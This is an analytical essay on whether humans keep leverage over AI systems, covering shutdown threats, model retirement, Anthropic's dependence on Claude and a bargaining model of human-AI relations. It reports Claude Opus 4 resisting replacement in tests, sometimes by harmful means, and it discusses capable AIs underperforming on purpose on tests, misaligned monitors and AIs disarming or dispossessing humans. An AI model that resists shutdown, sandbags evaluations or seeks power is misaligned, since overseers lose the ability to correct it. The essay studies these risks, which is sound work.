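AI systems might escape most human leverage long before they could survive without humans. Cotra describes a weaker milestone at which a thousand unskilled people could keep an AI population going. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people would put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the necessary work is spread across so many industries and places.

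The number of workers a system needs affects who can refuse. A strike in one essential industry could bring down a system that needs ten million workers. Cotra points out that a system that needs only 500 might get by with people it had coerced or who had willingly taken its side. The rest of humanity couldn't then stop it by refusing to work, although they could still try to reach the machines and turn them off.

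### When AI systems run the data centers

Human staff now decide which programs get chips, who can read the stored weights and when to replace a broken part. As AI systems take over these tasks, people may still own everything in the data center but find it harder to control.

A developer's order to stop a model would pass through software that AI systems operated. People could still stop the model by cutting the power, if they could get into the building and the model was not running elsewhere. Deleting its weights would be even less certain, because a system that manages backups could keep a copy or restore one. To keep the ability to stop and delete models, the developer would need switches, storage keys and network controls that the AI systems could not change, and staff who knew how to use them.

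Updates would stop being a separate source of leverage if AI systems could do their own research. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls AI "adequate" in a field when it can make at least some progress there with no humans at all. Farm machinery has never been adequate in this sense, since tractors and harvesters would sit idle without people to work on the farm. Cotra suspects that today's AI agents would get stuck within weeks if they had to do AI research alone, but she expects them to become adequate at it within a couple of years. Even then, people who controlled enough compute could prevent the research.

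An AI system would probably depend on humans longest for power and physical upkeep. If AI became adequate at producing and running its own chips, data centers and power plants, every human worker refusing to work would slow it down severely but no longer stop it. Its dispute payoff would then rise above zero. Cotra describes two further stages, one in which losing all the humans would do less harm than losing the AI, and another in which production would speed up without humans.

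People could delay AI self-sufficiency by keeping the physical work for themselves. Cotra notes that AI systems with all the necessary skills would still not be self-sufficient if humans kept building and maintaining the power plants. But she expects AI companies and chipmakers to hurry to automate their own work, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. Cost alone may keep people in these jobs for decades if Lee is right that the last 1% of a job is so hard to automate, but if Cotra is right, companies or governments would have to pay for slower and more expensive work to keep them there.

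## Can a developer credibly threaten to switch off a system it relies on?

A developer can switch its system off as long as people run the data centers and no copies exist elsewhere. It may still be unable to use that power as a threat, because a threat works only on a system that treats being switched off as a loss and changes its behavior to avoid it.

An employer can usually dismiss employees and also influence them through the fear of dismissal, including many it never dismisses. To influence an AI model in the same way, a developer needs a working off switch and a model that meets three conditions, which resemble those for a good hostage. The model has to treat being stopped as a loss, expect the developer to go through with it, and expect to avoid it by behaving well.

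A developer's dependence on a model affects its power to switch the model off differently from its power to threaten to do so. If stopping the model would cause severe losses, the developer may hesitate, but the switch still works once it decides to accept them. The threat can fail even when the switch works, because a capable model could predict that the developer would hesitate.

### From one session to every model

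The least disruptive option is to end a single session. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work in August 2026, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. The company would lose almost nothing by stopping one of them, so it could do this on slight suspicion. But the model would also lose little, because the same weights would still be running in all the other sessions. An agent intent on finishing its current task might treat an early stop as a loss, but every session ends eventually.

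Withdrawing one version of a model is more disruptive, but developers do it routinely. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and three versions of GPT-5.1 on March 11. The models kept running, because OpenAI still offered them to programmers who build them into other software. Such removals make a poor threat because they happen however the model behaves.

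A developer that finds a serious fault in its newest model can go back to an earlier one. It then gives up whatever the new model did better, and customers who were paying for those abilities may leave.

Stopping every model is by far the most expensive choice. The developer would lose its sales, and its engineers would lose the tool that now writes most of their code. It would still have to pay many of its bills. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of cloud computing. A developer can instead stop its models for a few hours or only for certain tasks, so it rarely has to choose between doing nothing and stopping everything.

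### What a working predecessor is worth

An older model that can take over protects a developer, as a trained stand-in protects any principal, by raising what the developer would get during a dispute. Suppose a new model's work is worth 100 a month. The model could bargain for something such as less review of its decisions, and would get nothing while switched off. If the developer had no other model, the two would split the 100 evenly. If an older model could take over at once and do work worth 80, they would split only the 20 that the new model adds, so its share would fall to 10.

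The developer would keep 90 a month instead of 50, so having the predecessor ready would be worth up to 40 a month. No current model is known to bargain like this, but the example shows how much the developer's bargaining position depends on its fallback.

The older model has to be ready to run. If the developer kept only its weights and needed three months to find servers and rebuild the software around it, the model would not help during a shorter dispute, though it would still limit the developer's long-run losses. But keeping old models ready is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

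A predecessor also becomes a worse substitute as the newer model improves and people build their work around it. If the developer trained both models in similar ways, they may share a dangerous habit, and a developer that stops the new model because of that habit has no safe fallback.

### How much does Anthropic rely on Claude?

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's IPO filing. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing each line themselves.

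These figures measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much Anthropic would lose without it. The filing does not define a contribution or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. Forty-five times as much code is unlikely to be 45 times as valuable. If Claude stopped, engineers could write code by hand again, but they would have to maintain a large body of software that they had mostly reviewed rather than written.

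Anthropic's research figures give a better idea of what it would lose by going back to an older model. Huamani reports that in August Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Six months earlier the share was practically zero. Claude was involved in some way in about 90% of the work, including large pieces it did under close direction. If the increase in Claude-led work came mainly from better models, Anthropic would lose much of that work by returning to the February model, but people could still use Claude as a closely supervised assistant. The loss would be considerable but far smaller than the 90% figure suggests.

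Montoro reports that Claude also helps with automated evaluations, safety audits, experiments and preparing training data. If Anthropic stopped all its models because it distrusted them, it would lose some of the tools it uses to find out what was wrong. It could instead use an older model for this work if it trusted that model more.

### The return of GPT-4o

The public's reliance on AI became visible in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

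Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how users reacted when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some complained that the change had broken the way they worked. Others missed GPT-4o's personality, and one wrote that it had helped them through anxiety and depression. GPT-5 came out on a Thursday, and by Sunday Sam Altman had said that GPT-4o would return. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers had also canceled their subscriptions.

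OpenAI brought GPT-4o back under pressure from its users. The model did not have to bargain for its return, and OpenAI had not withdrawn it as a punishment. A model can therefore be difficult to withdraw even if it has no interest in continuing, as long as enough people want to keep it. The episode also shows that a developer can bring back an older model within days if it has kept everything needed to run it.

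VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed the model again. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT about two weeks later. OpenAI (2026) explained that users had wanted more time to move their work, and that many liked GPT-4o's warmth. The company had since given its newer models more personality and more adjustable settings. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

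Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people. But GPT-4o proved much easier to replace six months later than the reaction in August had suggested. OpenAI made GPT-4o easier to withdraw mainly by waiting and by improving the substitute. A developer that had to stop a dangerous model immediately couldn't do either of these things.

### Would a model mind being replaced?

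The leverage a developer gains by threatening shutdown depends on whether the prospect changes the model's behavior, not on whether the model has feelings about it. A model could act to avoid shutdown without experiencing anything, either because it had learned to or because it could not finish a task after being switched off.

Anthropic has tested its models in fictional scenarios. When Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, faced replacement in these tests, it argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical ways of doing this, but sometimes turned to harmful ones when the scenario left it no other options.

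That last result suggests the model may have been protecting its aims more than its own operation. If so, a developer could not influence it much by threatening to replace it with a similar model, because the successor would pursue the same aims. Threatening to replace it with one with different aims might have more effect, but would also give it more reason to resist.

The tests show that a model can resist replacement under some conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Researchers wrote the scenarios and removed the easier alternatives. A model may also play the role a scenario seems to call for, or behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

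Anthropic has also interviewed models before or during their retirement. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, but asked the company to standardize the interviews and to help users who had become attached to particular models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, said it was "at peace" with retirement but hoped that its "spark" would survive in later models.

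Interviews are weak evidence too. Anthropic acknowledges that the setting and a model's trust in the company can bias its answers. Developers also train models how to respond to such questions, so a calm answer may show only that the training affected what the model says. These answers don't necessarily conflict with the fictional tests, because the tests used different models and gave them a chance to prevent their replacement, while the interviews asked for opinions. All of these findings come from one company studying its own models, so they are a poor guide to how other developers' models would respond.

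A developer may not want its model to treat shutdown as a loss. If the model did, the threat could influence it, but the model would also have a reason to prevent the developer from carrying it out. A model that doesn't care about shutdown is more likely to let people stop it, although the threat gives the developer no leverage.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its own models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The code's main purpose is for people to keep meaningful control over AI, according to Tilo (2026) in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*. The draft also rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights.

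If training along these lines succeeded, Microsoft could still stop its models, but threatening to do so would not influence them. The company would have to guide them through training and instructions instead. The draft is evidence of what Microsoft wants, but not of how its models behave, because the company had not yet used it in training. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

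### Keeping the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of later models it used heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post on his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz wrote that no other AI lab he knew of had gone this far. Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences, but it did not promise always to act on them.

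Anthropic's promise to store retired models makes retirement less final. A stored model does no work, but the company could run it again. Anthropic went further with Opus 3 by keeping it available to paying users after its retirement. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, which staff review before posting.

Suppose a model behaved as if its continued operation were worth 100, and as if it had a 30% chance of running again after retirement. Deletion would then count as a loss of 100, and retirement as a loss of 70. If the model could gain 80 by misbehaving, the threat of deletion would deter it but the threat of retirement would not. However, if resisting meant taking a risk that the model counted as a loss of 80, it would have reason to resist deletion but not retirement.

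Anthropic thus gives up some possible influence in return for a model that may be easier to stop. Its stated reasons for the promise included reducing resistance to shutdown, the interests of users and researchers, and the possibility that models' welfare matters. The exchange seems sensible if the company did not intend to control its models by threatening to delete them.

Anthropic's promise to keep model weights lasts only as long as the company does, which may also give a model a reason to care what happens to Anthropic. A model that valued being preserved would put its own weights at risk by ruining the company. This applies only if the model believes the promise and thinks nobody else would keep a copy. Storing the weights also helps Anthropic, because it cannot go back to an earlier model it has deleted.

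### A developer that stops alone

Competition makes it more expensive for a developer to switch off its models. Suppose a developer that did so for a month would lose 30 in sales during that month and another 70 from customers who left permanently for a rival. If its rivals switched off their models at the same time, those customers could not leave for them, and the developer would lose only 30.

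Anthropic appears to see itself as dependent on its own AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will not slow its most advanced development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, which the company calls "closing the loop." If Anthropic is right, switching Claude off would hurt the company's future models as well as its present sales.

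Industry leaders have acknowledged this pressure. In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that commercial incentives could lead to a "race to the bottom" in safety. Tilo also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. Neither statement commits a developer to stop its own models while competitors keep going.

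Competition makes it easier for the public to do without any one developer's models. The research firm Emarketer expected 36.6% of American internet users to use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% to use Google's Gemini and 5.4% to use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Because other products are so widely available, most people who lost access to one model could switch to another, and its developer may lose them for good. If all the developers stopped together, none would lose customers to the others, but the public would have no similar service to turn to.

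### The people at risk and the people at the switch

A developer also has less reason to stop a dangerous model if other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose stopping it would cost the developer 500, and leaving it running would cause damage of 10,000 if it turned out to be dangerous. If the developer bore all the damage, it would do better to stop the model whenever the chance of danger was above 5%. If it bore only a tenth, it would have a financial reason to stop the model only when the chance was above 50%.

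The damage could extend far beyond the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Most people exposed to such risks have no vote in the company.

Even inside the company, several groups share authority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can choose most of the board. The law also requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company in practice and notes that they and the employees together can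 overrule the trust.

This arrangement might make Anthropic more willing than an ordinary company to stop a model, because its directors don't answer only to people who want the highest profit. But it could also delay a decision if the founders and the trust disagreed about the danger. The cloud companies that own the machines can also stop a model, but they would lose business and may assume that the developer knows better whether the model is safe.

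Customers can also put pressure on a developer, but they are more likely to object to a shutdown than to demand one. They notice immediately when they lose a favorite model and can cancel their subscriptions the same day, whereas people who face a small risk from a model that keeps running may not know about it and may not be customers.

### A costly stop is still possible

A developer might still switch off an important model. People accept large losses when they think the alternative is worse, and the Pentagon removed Claude even though one of its senior officials expected the process to be very painful. A developer that discovered a serious danger would weigh the harm of stopping the model against the harm of continuing to run it, and would not have to persuade the model that it was willing to stop it.

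Some developers could also survive without sales for a while. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. It spent about $12 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, so its cash would cover roughly five years of computing at that rate. The money would run out sooner because Anthropic also has to pay its staff and has agreed to buy far more computing in future. But a shutdown of several weeks need not bankrupt it, so its savings help it in a dispute much as a strike fund helps a union.

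A developer may also have a reason to carry out a threat because of how doing so would affect later models. Those models may learn from published text how the developer treated earlier ones, and a model that learned the developer had repeatedly given in would have less reason to take its threats seriously. This reason applies only to models that would respond to such threats.

A developer can prepare in advance to make stopping less expensive. It can keep an older model ready to take over, make sure its engineers can still work without the newest one, and agree with rivals on when they would all stop. If these measures cut the cost of a stop from 500 to 100, the developer that bears a tenth of the damage would have a financial reason to stop when the chance of danger was above 10%, instead of 50%.

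## Does human leverage last as AI systems grow more capable?

People can still switch off an AI system they rely on, because they run the machines and can guard the weights. They will have less to withhold if later systems can do most human work, including keeping themselves running. Some economists and legal scholars nevertheless expect humans and AI to go on needing each other, and hope this will keep the relationship good for both. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to argue that mutual need will not be enough unless the AI also cares about people.

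### The case for lasting need

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than humans at every task. Suppose an hour's medical appointment is worth $1,000 if an AI conducts it and $200 if a human does. If the same computing power could do $2,000 of electrical engineering instead, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. The human should therefore see the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much. Economists call this the human's comparative advantage. Smith argues that cheaper computing would not remove it, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for AI.

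The argument depends on a limit on AI that does not apply equally to people. Computing power is such a limit, since people can live without chips, but energy is not. If AI's owners could turn energy into ever more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith compares this to horses, which motor vehicles replaced partly because stables took up valuable city land. Smith thinks governments would prevent mass starvation, and in 2026 also called for laws to stop data centers from using too much energy and land. The argument also depends on humans owning the AI and receiving its profits.

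*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that comparative advantage shows only that some human work will keep some value, and does not determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get most of the gains.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, writing for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022), argued that people remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power, at work and in politics, if AI helps them do things they could not do before. He argued that AI becomes a substitute for people if it copies what they already do.

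The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who no longer have useful skills could live on income from their property instead of work, much as retired people do, as long as AIs obey a law that protects that property. Hanson therefore thinks a law that humans and AIs both accept matters more than giving AIs the right values.

### Better off than what?

Mohseni asks whether humans would be better off with AI than they were before it. A bargain guarantees only that they do better than they would without an agreement, which could still leave them much worse off than before AI. Someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber may be making the best available choice, but would have been better off never meeting the robber.

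In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, which gives them a payoff of

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. Suppose AI raises s to 4. Humans then need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that they need a share of at least 0.1 to keep up the work and institutions that the AI relies on.

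Six more quantities describe the relationship.

| Symbol | Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | AI independence | The fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | Humans' loss | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans would lose if bargaining failed |
| γ | Cost humans can impose | The output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
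| p | AI bargaining power | Advantages such as patience and speed, from 0 to 1 |
| κ | Capability | How much the AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources |
| α | Alignment | The weight the AI gives to the human payoff instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1 |

Mohseni uses "care" and "goals" to describe what AI systems reliably do, without claiming that they feel anything. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its own output plus α times the human payoff. The two sides settle on a share by Nash's bargaining rule, adjusted to favor the side with more bargaining power.

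### What an indifferent AI would pay

An AI with α = 0 gives humans resources only in return for their help. It produces κ(1 − x) with that help, but only κθ without it, even using all the resources. It gains from an agreement only if x is less than 1 − θ. Since humans gain only if x is above 0.25, both can gain only if θ is below 0.75. An AI with θ = 0.6 would give up almost 40% of the resources if it had to. With θ = 0.8 it would give up less than 20%, which would leave humans with at most 0.55 instead of their earlier 0.63.

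This condition does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI a thousand times more capable would still give up almost half the resources if it needed humans for half its output. The AI's growing independence from humans ends the possibility of a good deal, and that independence may or may not grow with its capability.

Even an AI that depends heavily on humans may leave them with little. Suppose θ = 0, so the AI can produce nothing alone, but it has nearly all the bargaining power and δ = 0.5. If bargaining failed, humans would get half of 0.63, or 0.32. The AI therefore offers only the 0.1 share that keeps them productive. This gives humans about 0.33, barely more than they would get without an agreement and about half of what they had before AI.

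Mohseni also models a hypothetical path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, along with humans' losses if bargaining fails. Resources are slightly less productive in human hands than in the example above. With an indifferent AI, humans fall below their pre-AI payoff once the AI could achieve about a third of its productivity alone. A deal that is good for both sides remains possible until the AI could achieve about two-thirds. Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Such a deal was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining with an indifferent AI produced one in 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

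Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI's output. An AI that would lose a fraction γ of its output in a breakdown will agree to give up a share of almost 1 − θ + γ. If it no longer needs humans at all, γ has to be more than 0.25 for humans to be better off than before AI. If humans could destroy 3 units of output, γ would be 0.3 when the AI can produce 10 units, which is enough, but only 0.03 when it can produce 100. To keep their leverage, humans would have to increase the damage they can do as fast as the AI increased its output. An AI in this position would also do better without humans, so it would have a reason to disarm them.

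### How much would an independent AI have to care?

Once θ reaches 1, humans add nothing to the AI's output. If they cannot damage it either, every unit of resources they keep is a loss to an indifferent AI. Humans can then stay as well off as before only if the AI is sufficiently aligned.

Leaving humans a quarter of the resources costs the AI 0.25κ of its own output and gives humans 0.63. The AI gains from this only if

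0.63α > 0.25κ(1 − α).

Alignment has to be at least 0.80 when κ is 10 and at least 0.975 when κ is 100, whatever the bargaining rule. If the AI has all the bargaining power, these thresholds rise to about 0.87 and 0.985, because the AI then chooses the share and stops giving humans more as soon as another unit would be worth more to its own goal.

These figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. If Mohseni measured the AI's output in units ten times as large, the AI with κ = 10 would have κ = 1, and the first threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.28. A threshold of 0.80 therefore does not mean that an AI has to be "80% aligned" in any everyday sense. But in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 as κ grows.

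### Why the transition is dangerous

Humans might try to protect themselves by stopping AI development while they still have leverage, but this could leave both sides much worse off than they could have been. Suppose today's agreement gives humans 0.8 and the AI 2. If development continued until κ was 100, a 58% share of the resources would give humans 0.9 and leave the AI with 42, so both would be better off. But the later AI might have nearly all the bargaining power and leave humans with only 0.33, as in the earlier example. Humans who expect this will stop development now and keep their 0.8.

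The AI would promise the 58% in advance, but it might have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why a declining country may attack a rising one. A binding promise would solve the problem, but Mohseni points out that it would have to hold against an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. The terms would also depend on each side's bargaining power at the time of the agreement, so humans would do better to settle them early.

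A moderate amount of alignment can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans wastefully stop development in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI is indifferent, and in 86% if it is partly aligned (α = 0.8). The partly aligned AI treats humans better at first, so they have more to lose, but it doesn't care enough to keep treating them that well once it becomes powerful. These halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995.

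Humans also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, and testers have a 40% chance of catching it if it hides its ability. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 6, so it is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that. A well-aligned AI may hide its ability for the same reason, so catching an AI doing this would not prove that it was misaligned. This result holds only if highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans will let an apparently weak one continue. Researchers have already gotten language models to deliberately underperform on such tests.

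### Leverage without a rival supplier

The AI might depend heavily on something humans supply and still give very little in return. Suppose two countries can each make the chips the AI needs, and each has a payoff of 0.32 without a deal. If one asks for 0.7, the other can win the contract by asking for 0.6. They keep undercutting each other until the winner gets only 0.32, however badly the AI needs chips. Edgeworth's two Fridays weakened each other's bargaining position in the same way.

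A supplier therefore has leverage only if the AI cannot replace it with another, or if it acts together with other suppliers. Proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centers could preserve human leverage over AI, but they would mainly protect the companies or governments that had that control.

In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control everything the AI depends on. They stay above their pre-AI payoff without any alignment until θ passes about 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment level (α) of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5. But Mohseni assumed that the 95% had less bargaining power and would lose more in a breakdown. If they matched the 5% in both respects, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. The example therefore shows how far the interests of different groups could diverge, but not that control of chips alone would cause it.

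### Will AI stop needing people?

Mohseni assumes without proof that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. The rapid increase in the research that Claude leads at Anthropic is evidence that AI can take over intellectual work, but weaker evidence that it can take over physical work such as running mines and maintaining power lines. Cotra and Lee's forecasts of fully self-sufficient AI differ by decades. If new tasks that only humans can do keep appearing, θ might never get close to 1.

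Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade could survive even if AI became better than people at everything. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could repair its own servers more efficiently than people can, but it couldn't use the same computing power to steer repair robots and find primes. It might therefore hire people to do the repairs and pay them with something it could easily produce, such as a vaccine formula. As it got better at finding primes, it would give up more of them by doing its own repairs.

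Like Smith, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein recognize that this fails if energy is the scarce resource, because people need energy too. The AI would then have reason to seize the power supply and let humans starve. But they suggest that a more capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, and that greater capability could therefore make trade with humans more secure.

Comparative advantage shows that humans add something, so θ is below 1. Mohseni replies that they have to add more than the share they need. Suppose the AI would lose 2% of its output without human repairs. It would then give humans at most 2% of the resources, which would be worth only 0.08 to them when s is 4, compared with their pre-AI payoff of 1. If AI made resources so productive that s was 100, humans would need just 1% to match that payoff, and a payment of nearly 2% could be enough. But the AI would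 also have to be able to keep humans productive on that small a share.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the amount of resources people need to live well will shrink faster than their contribution to what AI produces. Mohseni notes that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far. Human workers also have to compete with simple machines, some of which may need little of the computing power that makes an AI's time valuable.

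### Are an AI's goals insatiable?

The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect holds only if the AI's use for resources grows without limit relative to humans' use for them. An AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible can always use another computer, but one whose goal is to run a single hospital well may have little use for extra resources after a certain point.

Mohseni tested both cases on the same combinations of parameter values. The AI needed an alignment of at least 0.9 in about 42% of the combinations when its gain from resources grew with its capability, and in none of them when the gain did not grow. But indifferent AIs failed to keep humans above their pre-AI payoff equally often in both cases, because capability does not affect whether exchange alone is enough. If AI goals are limited, humans need less alignment, but they still need some.

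Economic growth could also reduce the share of resources needed to satisfy humans. If κ rose from 10 to 100 but s rose from 4 to 40, humans would need only 2.5% of the resources to match their pre-AI payoff, and the minimum alignment would stay at 0.80. An AI that neither needed humans nor cared about them would still have no reason to leave them that much.

People may also want the ability to correct an AI, which is harder for the AI to grant without giving up much of its own goal. Suppose people give control a weight of 0.4 and consumption 0.6, and the AI expects to achieve 80% of its goal unless they correct it. If full control gave them a 50% chance of correcting it, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would accept that control only if its alignment were at least 0.5. If they were certain to correct it, the minimum would be 0.67. An AI that would lose by oversight must therefore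 be more aligned to accept it when the oversight is more effective, even if the AI's goal is limited.

### Many AIs instead of one

In most of the model, all AI systems bargain as one party. If they competed for human help instead, humans would get a larger share of the resources, but never more than 1 − θ, which is a tenth when θ is 0.9. Copies of one model, or several models from one developer, might not compete at all.

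Competition can also favor the AIs that leave the least for people. Suppose an aligned AI leaves humans a quarter of its resources, a misaligned one leaves them nothing, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors take half the resources of any misaligned AI they catch, they have to catch more than half of the misaligned AIs to stop them from spreading. If the monitors are AIs themselves, misaligned systems may also weaken the monitoring. For example, if the monitors catch 90% when all of them are aligned, and proportionally fewer as misaligned AIs join them, misaligned AIs will take over once they exceed about 44% of the population.

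One generous AI could not solve this problem alone. Each AI that cares about humans benefits when another AI spends resources on them, so less caring AIs can grow faster by leaving this to the most caring. Mohseni concludes that every AI with substantial resources has to be well aligned.

Today's AI models spread differently, since they own no resources and developers decide which ones to copy, improve or withdraw. Mohseni's model can allow for such choices because it counts withdrawal by a developer as a penalty, but developers and customers may reward something other than care for people. For example, users pressed OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o partly because they liked its personality.

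### Would AI simply leave people alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) favors giving AIs legal rights so that they can pursue their goals openly. In the discussion that followed, Barnett argued that as humans lost influence, harming them would become easier but also less worthwhile, just as people today rarely have reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who control no governments and seldom stand in anyone's way. Barnett also expected humans to remain able to negotiate, and suggested that AIs might protect weaker agents because newer models could surpass them too.

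A critic replied that humans would still own things AIs wanted, so AIs that cared nothing for people could all gain by agreeing to kill them and divide their property. A negotiated settlement might avoid this, but it would amount to extortion, and its terms would get worse for humans as the AIs had less to fear from a fight. Barnett answered that AI would create so much wealth that even such a settlement would probably leave humans better off than if AI had never existed. For example, people might still enjoy a comfortable retirement.

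Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, δ is 0 and people keep their pre-AI payoff after the AI stops needing them. But δ can be positive without violence, because AIs might outbid people for land and energy. An AI that neither needs people nor cares about them has no reason to share new wealth with them, even if Barnett is right about the amount.

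Salib and Goldstein place more weight on how much a war would destroy. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so each would expect to get 40%. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1%, the AI would expect about 94%, and any peaceful deal would leave humans less than 6%. When s is 4, that share would be worth about 0.21 to them. Both sides would still have a reason to keep the peace, but humans would be much worse off than before AI.

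Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. At present, they argue, a company has reason to switch off a misaligned AI, and the AI has reason to strike first. Rights would let both sides gain from repeated trade. They would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could fine AIs or bar them from certain business. The law could then prohibit AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from getting better at tasks where humans still have an advantage.

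They also suggest ways to ensure that AIs would still lose heavily by attacking humans. An off switch that worked only some of the time could be enough, as could a system that crippled the production of advanced chips if AIs seized power. Losing that production might hurt AIs badly but do less harm to people, who can use simpler chips for most purposes. In Mohseni's terms, both measures would raise γ.

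Salib and Goldstein concede that their plan would fail with an AI that faced almost no risk from humans and gained nothing by trading with them. They expect that only an extremely powerful system would reach that point. Mohseni requires more than peace, so in the model the relationship can fail much earlier, while both sides still prefer trade to war. Mohseni also doubts that law could permanently replace leverage. If humans can no longer enforce the law, they will need either another AI to enforce it or an AI that obeys it without outside pressure, and either would have to be aligned in some sense.

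### Institutions that no longer need people

People can lose leverage even if AI does not bargain for itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human work and thought. As Mohseni describes the argument, that reason disappears when AI can replace both. Sultans who could import slave soldiers likewise had less need to bargain with local notables.

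Mohseni's model can represent this case if the second party is the group of people who control the AI and α is how much they care about everyone else. A perfectly obedient AI would not solve the problem, because it would obey that group. Mohseni cites a related pattern in which governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. The model gives clearer conditions for when people lose out, while Kulveit and colleagues explain how this might happen through many separate decisions to automate, without anyone negotiating over the result.

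Many parties may decide separately whether to continue development, which also casts doubt on the model's account of the transition. In Mohseni's model, humanity can stop development whenever the future looks worse than the present. But a developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a rival, and the people who control the AI may gain from continuing even if most others lose. Humans could therefore continue in cases where the model predicts they would stop.

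The model also has no separate measure of how much humans rely on AI. Growing reliance could be interpreted as raising δ, though Mohseni doesn't state this. A society that has let AI run its farms, hospitals and power grid might be unable to go back to its old ways of working if the relationship broke down. It would then be worse off than before AI, even if the AI never attacked it.

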